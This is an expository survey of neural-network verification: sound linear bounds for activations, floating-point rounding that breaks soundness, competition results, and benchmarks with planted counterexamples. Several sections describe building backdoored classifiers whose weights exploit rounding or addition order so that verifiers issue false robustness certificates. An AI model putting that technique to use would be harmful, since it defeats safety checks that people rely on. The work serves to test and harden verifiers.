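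Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, follow the fit-and-shift recipe in their verifier, PROVER. To get a lower plane Ax + By + C for σ(x)tanh(y), it does the following:

1. Draw 100 random points from the rectangle.
2. Solve a linear program for the plane with the smallest total gap to the surface at those points, among planes that are on or below the surface at each of them.
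3. Compute the smallest value of F(x, y) = σ(x)tanh(y) − (Ax + By + C) on the whole rectangle, and add it to C. This value is negative if the plane is too high anywhere, so adding it lowers the plane.

The last step makes the plane sound, and it has to be exact. The minimum of a smooth function on a rectangle is at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. With s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), the slope of F in the x direction is zero when s(1 − s)t = A, and the slope in the y direction is zero when s(1 − t²) = B. Each equation is easy to solve on an edge, where either s or t is fixed. In the interior both must hold, and eliminating t gives

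s²(1 − s)² − Bs(1 − s)² − A² = 0.

This equation has at most four solutions, so PROVER evaluates F at a short list of points and takes the smallest value. For σ(x)y the list is shorter, because every interior point where both slopes are zero is a saddle and can't be the minimum.

For example, take the candidate plane 0.38y with x and y both between −1 and 1. The largest violation at a corner is 0.1768, at (1, −1). But along the edge x = 1, the slope of the violation is zero at y = −0.854, where the plane is 0.1822 too high. A program that checked only the corners would lower the plane by 0.1768, leaving it about 0.005 too high at that point and therefore unsound.

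The worked example in the PROVER paper mistakenly gives 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01 as a lower bound for x in [0.4, 1.6] and y in [−0.79, 0.62]. At the corner (1.6, −0.79), the plane is at −0.29, above the surface at −0.55. The printed interval for y is probably wrong, since the network in the example can produce y = 0.77, which is outside it. The proof of the shift doesn't depend on these numbers.

PROVER can also combine several planes. It repeats the fit with samples from each of four triangular parts of the rectangle, shifts every plane so that it is sound on the whole rectangle, and takes a weighted average of these four planes and the original. A weighted average of sound lower planes is sound if the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. The paper's formula requires only that they add up to 1, which would also allow weights of 2 and −1, but the algorithm computes them with a softmax function,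 whose outputs are always positive. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights without making the bound unsound, just as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on the first 100 correctly classified inputs for each model. On a two-layer LSTM for handwritten digits, with a perturbation of 0.013, single planes certified 39% of inputs and the optimised averages certified 89%. They also certified classifiers of spoken words, which earlier tools could not handle. On a set of 35 words, the optimised version certified 46% of recordings when the perturbation was 100 decibels quieter than the signal.

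*POPQORN* (2019) had already used planes for LSTMs. It argues that bounding planes must exist because both variables have limited ranges and the function is continuous. It then searches for good planes by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. The existence argument doesn't show that the plane this search returns is sound, because gradient descent may satisfy a constraint only approximately. The plane still needs a rigorous limit on its worst violation.

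Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER and POPQORN on ten images of digits, each cut into seven strips, and measured the largest perturbation each tool could certify for each strip. PROVER certified larger perturbations for every strip. For the first strip, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with optimised averages, while POPQORN took 2,160. A test of ten images on one small network is enough to show the difference in speed, but it is weak evidence about precision on other tasks.

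### A solver proof for each line

PROVER's list of points is specific to two products. In *LinSyn*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) wanted a method that needs only the definition of the activation function, so that it would work for newer functions such as GELU and swish, which is x multiplied by sigmoid(x). The library auto_LiRPA could bound swish only by bounding the sigmoid first and then the product, and the second step ignores that both factors depend on the same x. On [−1.5, 5.5], the resulting lower line is −1.32 at x = 5.5, where swish is about 5.48.

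LinSyn treats the function as a whole. It fits a line or plane to a grid of points with a linear program, as PROVER does with random points. It then estimates the worst violation with a fast local search and shifts the bound by that amount plus a little over a millionth. The shifted bound may still be unsound, since the local search can miss the worst point, so LinSyn passes it to dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions. If dReal can't prove the bound, LinSyn shifts it by another millionth and tries again.

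dReal computes a guaranteed range for the gap between the bound and the function on the whole interval. If the range doesn't exclude a violation, dReal splits the interval and repeats the calculation on each piece. It may give up on a very small piece and report a violation that doesn't exist, which costs LinSyn another attempt and a slightly looser bound. But when dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof. A poor estimate from the local search therefore can't make the final bound unsound.

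Paulsen and Wang tested nine networks on 100 random inputs each, leaving out the ones a network misclassified. On images of handwritten digits, LinSyn certified 76% for the swish network and 72% for the GELU network, while auto_LiRPA certified 34% and 1%. LinSyn was slower, taking 796 seconds on the swish network compared with 15 for auto_LiRPA, and 814 compared with 359 on the GELU network.

On an ordinary LSTM that rates film reviews, LinSyn certified 91% of inputs and auto_LiRPA certified 93%. Paulsen and Wang explain that splitting σ(x)tanh(y) into its factors loses little because x and y are separate variables. POPQORN also certified 93%, but it took 1,517 seconds. LinSyn took 1,074 seconds, even though it proves every plane with a solver.

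### One calculation for every slope

Each of LinSyn's proofs covers one line on one interval, so a verifier like α-CROWN, which changes the slopes at every step of its search, would need new proofs at every step. The networks for handwritten digits have 2,608 neurons, so a search with 40 steps would need more than 200,000 solver proofs per image.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid this with a method called SLiR. For an activation function f and any slope m, they set the constant of the upper line to

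b(m) = the largest value of f(y) − my for y in [l, u].

The line my + b(m) is sound for every m, by the same argument as before. The search can therefore choose any slope, as long as the program never underestimates b(m).

For some functions the exact value is easy to find. The maximum is either at an end of the interval or at a point where the slope of f equals m, and for sigmoid and tanh a formula gives those points. For tanh with m = 0.816 they are ±0.4586, and b(m) is 0.0547. The paper misprints artanh, the inverse of tanh, as arctan in its formula for tanh. A program that followed the misprinted formula would check ±0.405 instead, return 0.0544, and produce an unsound line.

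For GELU, swish and many other activation functions, no such formula exists. SLiR then builds a piecewise linear function that is never below f and uses it in place of f to compute b(m), so the result is never too low. On each piece, the replacement minus m·y is largest at one of the two ends, so the program only has to check the ends. Because the pieces may not meet, it has to check the values on both sides of each jump.

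SLiR builds the replacement by fitting straight pieces to f and raising each one by a rigorous shift. It computes the shift with Piyavskii's method, which refines the grid rule. From each sample, the method draws lines that rise at the largest slope the error can have. The lines from neighbouring samples meet at a peak, and the error between those samples can't be above the lines. In the tanh example with five grid points and L = 0.4, the highest peak is at about 0.127, so 0.816y + 0.127 is a sound line, compared with 0.816y + 0.1545 from the grid rule. The method takes its next sample directly below the highest peak, which lowers the limit to about 0.100. It can stop at any time, because the highest remaining peak is always a valid limit.

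Kern and colleagues tighten the peaks further by using separate limits for how fast f(y) − my can rise and fall. The usual limit in both directions is the Lipschitz constant of f plus |m|, which is 1.816 for tanh with m = 0.816. But the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the difference can't rise faster than 1 − 0.816 = 0.184. The limit on its fall stays at 1.816.

SLiR builds the replacement function once for each layer, on an interval wide enough for all the layer's neurons, and reuses it for every slope. It also limits the slopes to a useful range, which it estimates from sampled points. An error in this range can't make a line unsound, because b(m) gives a sound line for any slope. Across six networks, the search verified 360 images of digits with the limit and 340 without it.

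The tests used 100 images per network, excluding misclassified ones. For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The table gives the number of images verified for each activation function. The second column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample. No sound verifier can verify more images than this.

| Activation | No counterexample found | LinSyn | α-CROWN | SLiR |
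|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 72 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 47 | 76 |
| Log-log | 85 | 23 | failed | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | not supported | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | not supported | 9 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | not supported | 3 | 25 |

The paper's headline figure of 7.8 times more verified properties comes from LiSHT, where the best earlier tool verified 11 images. On the three functions that LinSyn supports, the gain is much smaller, from 171 images to 183. Before any slope search, SLiR's starting lines also verified 171 images, in 1,522 seconds compared with 4,076 for LinSyn. However, Kern and colleagues had to replace one of LinSyn's software libraries and warn that this may have affected its times. With the slope search, SLiR took about 16,500 seconds in total on these functions.

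The search made little difference on CIFAR-10. SLiR verified 72 images for the three functions, and LinSyn verified 70. No tool verified any images for LiSHT, although the attack had failed on 56.

SLiR's advantage nearly disappears for functions that experts have already studied. On a sigmoid network, SLiR with exact shifts and α-CROWN each verified 33 images. On a tanh network, SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN 20. α-CROWN took about two thirds as long as SLiR.

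### What has to be proved again

These methods differ in how much of the proof is done before the verifier runs. A mathematician can prove a rule for all S-shaped functions and all intervals, and then the verifier only has to apply it. A method that accepts any function has to do more of the proof while it runs.

| Method | Proved once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet's rules | which lines are sound for any S-shaped function, and that the search stays on the safe side | a comparison of slopes and a few search steps for each interval |
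| König and colleagues' search | which tangents are sound | a check of each line for every setting that SMAC tries |
| PROVER | where the worst violation of a plane can be | evaluating those points for each plane |
| LinSyn | that a "no violation" answer from dReal is a proof | a solver proof for each line or plane |
| SLiR, exact | where the slope of f equals m | evaluating those points for each interval and slope |
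| SLiR, straight pieces | a limit on the slope of f | a rigorous shift for each piece, then evaluating the ends for each interval and slope |

A proof made in advance makes the verifier faster but takes expert work for each new function. By Kern and colleagues' count, α-CROWN uses 1,340 lines of code for its bounds on the one-variable functions that both tools support, while SLiR uses 154. The extra work doesn't always produce better bounding lines. With its expert-written lines for GELU, α-CROWN verified 64 images of digits before any slope search, while SLiR verified 72 with lines it computed automatically.

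## When the mathematics is sound and the arithmetic is not

The proofs behind these methods assume that verifiers and networks calculate with real numbers. But computers keep a limited number of digits and round almost every result. Rounding in the verifier or the network can produce a false certificate even if the proof is correct.

Many networks run in single precision, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and 2²⁵, the numbers in this format are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 0.4 rounds to 2²⁴. Now take the network

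N(x) = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic, N(x) equals x for every x ≥ 0, so N(0.4) is 0.4. In single precision, N(x) is 0 for every x from 0 to 1, including x = 0.4. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives N(0.4) as 0.4 to eight decimal places.

### Exact, computed and deployed soundness

Suppose the property is N(x) − 0.3 > 0 for x between 0.4 and 1. In exact arithmetic the smallest value is 0.1, so the property is true, and a verifier that makes no rounding errors can prove it. But the same network deployed in single precision gives −0.3 at every input in the region.

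The verifier's own rounding can also lead it to certify a false property. Suppose the property is that 0.3 − N(x) > 0 for all x between 0 and 0.4. In exact arithmetic, this fails at x = 0.4. A verifier that works in single precision computes 2²⁴ as the upper end of the pre-activation interval, concludes that N(x) is at most 0, and returns "verified". This certificate is false for the exact network and for one deployed in double precision, though it happens to be true for one deployed in single precision.

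A claim of soundness can therefore mean three things. A method has exact soundness if its certificates would be true of the exact network when the verifier also calculates with real numbers. The proofs for CROWN, PROVER and SLiR establish exact soundness. A verifier has computed soundness if the certificates it issues, after rounding, are true of the exact network. It has deployed soundness if they are true of the network that people run. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls computed soundness "theoretical" and deployed soundness "practical".

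Deployed soundness is the hardest to establish because rounded sums depend on the order of additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware. A deployed network can therefore have several possible outputs for the same input, and the property must hold for all of them.

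### The first demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the label, and adjusted that image's pixels by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

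They tried this on 64 images with five of the ways PyTorch computes convolutions, and found a counterexample to the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. The experiment doesn't separate errors in the verifier's arithmetic from rounding in the network.

CROWN could not certify any of the darkened digit images because its bounds were too loose to prove a property that was only just true. Jia and Rinard had to design a network to make CROWN issue a false certificate. When CROWN can prove that a ReLU is always active, it merges the layers on either side into one, and the merged weights round differently from the original layers. CROWN certified the network, but a nearby input changed the label in all five implementations.

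According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked only the verifier's arithmetic. They built a network with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and chose its weights to cause numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver. The network misled the verifiers MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not β-CROWN or the bound-propagation tools DeepPoly and DeepZ.

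### A proof about the order of additions

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concerns verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. Its formal results need only a network that adds up constants.

The first result is that the verifier's final interval contains the deployed network's output if the verifier is given the network's precision and order of addition, and adds intervals in the same order, rounding each lower end down and each upper end up. The proof goes through the additions one at a time. If two intervals contain the two numbers the network adds, the rounded-down sum of the lower ends can't exceed the network's rounded sum, and the rounded-up sum of the upper ends can't be less than it.

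A verifier can't guarantee its bounds if it doesn't know the order in which the network adds numbers. For example, in single precision, a verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ gets exactly 2²⁴ + 2, but a network that computes (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 rounds away each 1 and returns 2²⁴, which is outside the verifier's interval. More precise arithmetic in the verifier can't help, since its result is already exact.

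No simple rule finds the worst order either. Starting with the largest number gives the smallest result in the last example, but for 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 it gives the larger result, 2²⁴ + 6, while starting with the smallest gives 2²⁴ + 4. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic when a network only adds constants, so the result applies to them too.

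### Backdoors that react to the hardware

To test real verifiers, the paper adds a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor contains a neuron whose inputs are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights and bias. Depending on this sum, the network either works normally, with an accuracy of 98.11%, or shifts its scores by one class, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

The table lists the sums, where ω is the number at which adding 1 first has no effect (2²⁴ in single precision and 2⁵³ in double). The paper ran the three order-dependent networks in eight environments, using PyTorch or Flux, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. It then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images each.

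| Backdoor | Sum | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | in single precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 15 blocks, each with four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four of −ω/4 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

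Small changes in the environment could trigger a backdoor. With PyTorch on the graphics processor, the Order1 network misclassified almost every image when given one at a time, but worked normally with batches of ten. For the precision backdoor, the verifiers certified between 94% and 97% of the images as robust, the same as for the original network.

No environment triggered the Order3 backdoor, so its certificates are false only for possible but unobserved orders of addition. The success with Order1 is weak evidence about deployed soundness, because its sum in exact arithmetic is 15, which triggers the backdoor, and any verifier with computed soundness therefore has to reject that network.

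The single-precision version of β-CROWN needed a separate test, which used a backdoored network that misbehaves in double precision. That network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, where the sum is 1, so β-CROWN failed at computed soundness when it certified the network. The paper, however, presents its results as failures of verifiers that have computed soundness. Its appendix notes that the library behind β-CROWN ignores rounding errors completely.

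An attacker would need to control the weights. The paper notes that weights this large are easy to notice, but suggests spreading them over several layers to make them less obvious. It also proposes that verifiers target the deployed network and make strong assumptions about the environment, preferably one with a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow exactly. It does not offer a verifier with deployed soundness.

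### Outward rounding and JET

Outward rounding means rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, usually by switching the processor's rounding mode. In the example with 0.3 − N(x), a verifier that rounds outwards in single precision computes 2²⁴ + 2 as the upper end of the interval. It can then prove only that N(x) is at most 2, so it returns "unknown" instead of a false certificate. Outward rounding gives computed soundness but loosens the bounds, and here the loss is large because single-precision numbers are so widely spaced at this magnitude.

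Few verifiers round outwards throughout. Ladner and colleagues repeat the PyRAT developers' claim that the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. The claim doesn't extend to GPUs because PyRAT uses PyTorch there, and PyTorch gives no control over the rounding mode. Other tools round their bounds outwards but pass difficult cases to a mixed-integer solver that doesn't.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a solver that rounds outwards on both kinds of processor. JET treats the network as a set of equations and looks for an input that violates the property. It gives every variable an interval and narrows the intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated property. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the region contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET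 runs the network at the midpoint of the remaining box of inputs, and if the midpoint is not a counterexample, it cuts the box in two and repeats. It returns "unknown" if it is left with boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ that it can't rule out.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine instances of SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers. They turned off the quick searches for counterexamples that many tools run first, and allowed five minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN wrongly answered "unsat" on two instances that have counterexamples, and made one of these errors on both the CPU and the GPU. PyRAT gave the same two wrong answers on the GPU. On the CPU, with sound rounding, PyRAT gave no wrong answers but finished only one instance. Tsao and Talbot attribute the low count to the time spent switching rounding modes.

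SAT-ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that it encodes logical formulas, with inputs of 0 and 1 standing for false and true. A counterexample must make the network's second output 0 or less, but any input containing a value other than 0 or 1 makes that output positive. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points where the output is exactly 0, and the slightest error in the wrong direction makes a verifier miss them. This makes rounding a plausible cause of the wrong answers, but Tsao and Talbot report no runs at higher precision that would confirm it. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where its searches for counterexamples were turned on.

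JET also gave no wrong answers, but it finished only two of the nine instances, and both answers were "sat". Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the counterexample, so the test provides no evidence about JET's proofs. The reason to trust those proofs is the mathematical argument for outward rounding. NeuralSAT solved eight instances correctly and crashed on the ninth.

Tsao and Talbot also gave Gurobi a system of six equations with sines and cosines. IBEX, a solver with outward rounding, computed intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution, and three of the six values in Gurobi's solution fell outside them. The differences were smaller than 10⁻¹³. Gurobi's answers are therefore not exact, but the test does not show that such errors change the verdict on a network.

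### An error allowance that covers every order

A verifier can also allow for the deployed network's rounding. DeepPoly and DeepZ widen each interval a little at every addition, using a technique Miné published in 2004. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that this isn't enough if the order of the network's additions is unknown. For example, when summing nine ones and 2²⁴, a verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of about 2²⁴ + 4 after widening, but a network that starts from 2²⁴ returns 2²⁴.

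The allowance has to depend on the number of additions. In single precision each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, if the result isn't extremely close to zero. For a weighted sum of n terms, the total error is then at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the absolute values of the terms),

whatever the order. For the nine ones and 2²⁴, the allowance is about 10, so the lower bound is about 2²⁴ − 1, which is low enough. For the Order3 backdoor the exact sum is 512 and the allowance is about 1,028, so the possible range includes the value 0 that triggers it. A verifier therefore doesn't have to find the worst order, which may be NP-hard, as long as it can limit how bad that order is.

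Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a certificate on this formula. The usual Lipschitz check, that the margin at x is larger than Lε, is not enough here, because a deployed network's output changes in steps and so has no Lipschitz constant L. N, for instance, jumps from 0 to 2 in single precision as x passes 1. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and requires

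m(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m(x) is the margin that the deployed network produces at x. E₁ limits how far m(x) can be from the exact margin at x. Subtracting Lε then gives a lower bound on the exact margin anywhere in the ball, and subtracting E₂, the largest possible rounding error in the ball, gives a lower bound on the deployed margin there.

To compute E₁ and E₂, the method tracks the rounding error through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the layer's Lipschitz constant and adds new rounding error. The method also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format, since the error formula doesn't apply when one does.

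Murray reports that the check takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most of the models tested, with CIFAR-10 as the exception. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the rounding allowances become too large for the check to certify anything useful. For comparison, GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding on graphics processors, certified almost nothing in single precision on four of five image models. The theorem covers activations that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, but not sigmoid or tanh. It also assumes that the network computes each weighted sum directly, so it doesn't cover the Winograd algorithm.

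### Changing the network's arithmetic

Jia and Rinard consider removing the rounding altogether. Some solvers can handle mixed-integer programs using exact fractions, but nobody had tested whether they are fast enough for verification. The solvers' results would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

Quantised networks are more practical. They restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so every product is a multiple of some number s. If s is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the program can round each sum to the nearest multiple of s and recover the exact value. The result no longer depends on the hardware or the order of additions, so the exact and deployed networks are the same. However, developers have to train a different kind of network, and in 2020 researchers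 had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

### Whether rounding matters only near the boundary

Rounding errors are tiny, so one might expect them to change the label only if the margin is tiny too. Murray tested this on a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier's computation is therefore sound, and any false certificate must come from rounding in the deployed network.

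The tests used three ordinarily trained image classifiers in single precision. False certificates existed, but only for balls with a radius between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none. The search could have missed some, but the result supports the reply for networks like these. Jia and Rinard had to darken each image until MIPVerify could barely certify it, which also supports the reply.

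In the network for handwritten digits, Murray then added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. Single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the useful digits before the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Lipschitz constants don't depend on biases, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but the search refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes to the other two networks, the search refuted 204 and 370 of their certificates (2.5% and 7.9%).

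The reply therefore describes ordinary networks reasonably well, but a verifier can't rely on it without checking how large the rounding errors are. Verifying a property for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 leaves a safety margin for these errors, but Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, because the margin needed depends on the network and an attacker can make it larger. An allowance like Murray's is also a safety margin, but it comes with a proof that it is large enough.

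### The competition's tolerance rule

Organisers of verification competitions have to decide which numerical results to accept. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property with no counterexample may have one once the constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both answers would count as correct.

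Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the outputs against the output constraints. If the outputs satisfy the constraints exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that answered "unsat". If they satisfy them only to within 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class. The tool that produced it still gets full points, since its own arithmetic may have differed slightly from the reference run, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise anyone else.

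This protects a tool with a correct proof from a counterexample that exists only because of the tolerance, but not from rounding in the reference run. The property N(x) − 0.3 > 0 on [0.4, 1] is true in exact arithmetic, but a reference run in single precision would give −0.3, and the organisers would count a correct "unsat" as an error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has finite precision and that the verdict on borderline cases can depend on numerical details. The software is fixed, but the processor depends on the machine each team chose, so even the reference network may not be identical for every tool.

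## How unsound verifiers are found, and how proofs can be checked

Refuting a false "verified" result requires a counterexample, and on a hard instance every tool may fail to find one. The false result then looks unusually strong, because one verifier seems to have solved an instance that the others could not.

### A perfect score in 2023

Marabou's result on vision transformers in the 2023 competition was of this kind. Transformers contain attention layers, which multiply the outputs of neurons together and are hard to bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which asks whether changes of at most 1/255 per pixel can alter the label of a CIFAR-10 image. The team excluded images that plain CROWN could easily verify and images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. That left 100 images for each of two networks, and nobody knew the right answer for any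 of them.

Marabou verified every image, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists typical times of about a minute per image. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that the tool finished second overall in the 2023 competition.

Zhou and colleagues trace the false certificates to an external solver, but the exact cause is still unknown. When the same version of Marabou failed a later test on transformers and tanh networks, its developers suspected a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. This is plausible but unconfirmed. It would fit the transformers, because products of neuron outputs give quadratic constraints. According to *Marabou 2.0*, the tool's encoding for linear and mixed-integer solvers also handles products, softmax, sigmoid and tanh, while its own case-splitting search doesn't.

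The α,β-CROWN team had filtered the images, which removed most of the instances that could have exposed the error. The team now warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers (Ladner et al.). It deliberately kept some instances with known counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, where they make up about 18% of the total.

The transformer benchmark produced another perfect score in 2026, when ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, verified all 200 images. α,β-CROWN verified 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT verified 35 instances and α,β-CROWN 127. ACT may have a method that suits transformers, since it came close to the leaders on some other benchmarks. But we can't tell from its score whether it does or whether this is a repeat of 2023, and Ladner and colleagues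 don't comment on it.

### What the competition can catch

When tools disagree, the competition checks the claimed counterexample to find out which tool is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023) uses the same test, then shrinks the network that triggered the bug so that developers can trace it more easily. Neither method works if every tool answers "verified" or "unknown", because there is no counterexample to check.

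The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer is limited because the organisers count a negative total on a benchmark as zero. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points in the final ranking, so a tool can lose at most 100 points on one benchmark, however many errors it makes.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect.

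| Tool | Incorrect answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware classifiers (2), ACAS Xu (1), control certificates (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT-ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT-ReLU |
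| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine false certificates with "violated" answers that lacked a valid counterexample. The unsupported "violated" answers are much less dangerous. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate produced no valid counterexamples, so most of its errors were probably of the less dangerous kind.

The report doesn't explain the other errors, but its tables narrow some of them down. On ACAS Xu, ACT correctly answered 132 of the 139 properties that hold and 46 of the 47 that have counterexamples, so at most one of its three errors was a false certificate. On the distribution-shift benchmark, it verified all 64 properties that hold, and its seven errors were on the seven remaining properties with counterexamples. For each of those, it either issued a false certificate or found a violation but returned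 a bad counterexample.

SobolBox, which bases its "verified" answers on samples, seems to have earned ten points under the rules for a guess that nobody could refute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 image-generator instances, eight as "verified" and twelve as "violated". SobolBox answered all 21. The organisers rejected two of its answers and credited it with nine "verified" results, one more than any other tool. The extra result seems to be for the one instance that the leading tools couldn't settle.

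If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 140 more points and overtaken PyRAT for third place. Kaulen and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025, when it came second, so the stricter check on counterexamples introduced in 2026 may explain many of these errors.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to test verifiers without relying on another tool to find a counterexample. They train a network to make a mistake at a point they have chosen and to behave correctly everywhere else an attack is likely to search. Because they know where the mistake is, they know that a "verified" result for a region containing that point is wrong.

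The inputs are lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with random labels. For each of ten inputs x₀ per network, the researchers plant a point near a corner of the region, where every coordinate differs from x₀ by between 98% and 100% of ε. Training then has two goals:

1. At the planted point, the wrong class should win by 0.01. The network gains nothing from a larger margin, because that would make the point easier for an attack to find.
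2. At every point that an attack finds, the correct class should win. The network trains on the 300 most recent attack points for each input, because training on only the newest one tended to undo what it had learned from earlier ones.

The researchers tested both techniques on four networks. When they trained on only the newest attack point, or on the last ten, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. When they trained without the limit on the margin, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 when they used both techniques.

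After training, they attacked each network again with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks did not find. The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, covering convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. It also has 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that "verified" is always wrong.

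The mistakes occupy very little space. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only 0.00026 away from the planted counterexample. If the misclassified area is about that wide in every direction, it fills less than one part in 10⁸⁰ of the region, so random testing has no realistic chance of finding it.

### The bugs that SoundnessBench found

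Zhou and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou 100 seconds per instance. Three of the tools issued false certificates.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9 or 6, NeuralSAT 9 or 3 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |
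| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | Marabou 2023: 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |

Where two numbers appear, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second is for splitting on inputs. Marabou 2023 also verified all the ordinary transformer instances, so its answer hardly depended on whether a counterexample existed. The 2024 version gave no false certificates, but it no longer supports transformers.

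An average-pooling layer slides a small window over an image and outputs the average at each position. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride. The researchers traced the average-pooling failures to the code's assumption that the stride equals the width of the window, so windows never overlap. The code gave no warning when this was false.

Such an assumption can lead to a false certificate. For example, suppose a window two pixels wide moves one pixel at a time across three pixels with values between −1 and 1. The outputs are the averages (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₂ + x₃)/2, and their sum can be as low as −2. A program that assumes windows don't overlap, and counts x₂ only in the first average, computes a minimum of −1.5. It would then falsely certify that the sum is always above −1.8.

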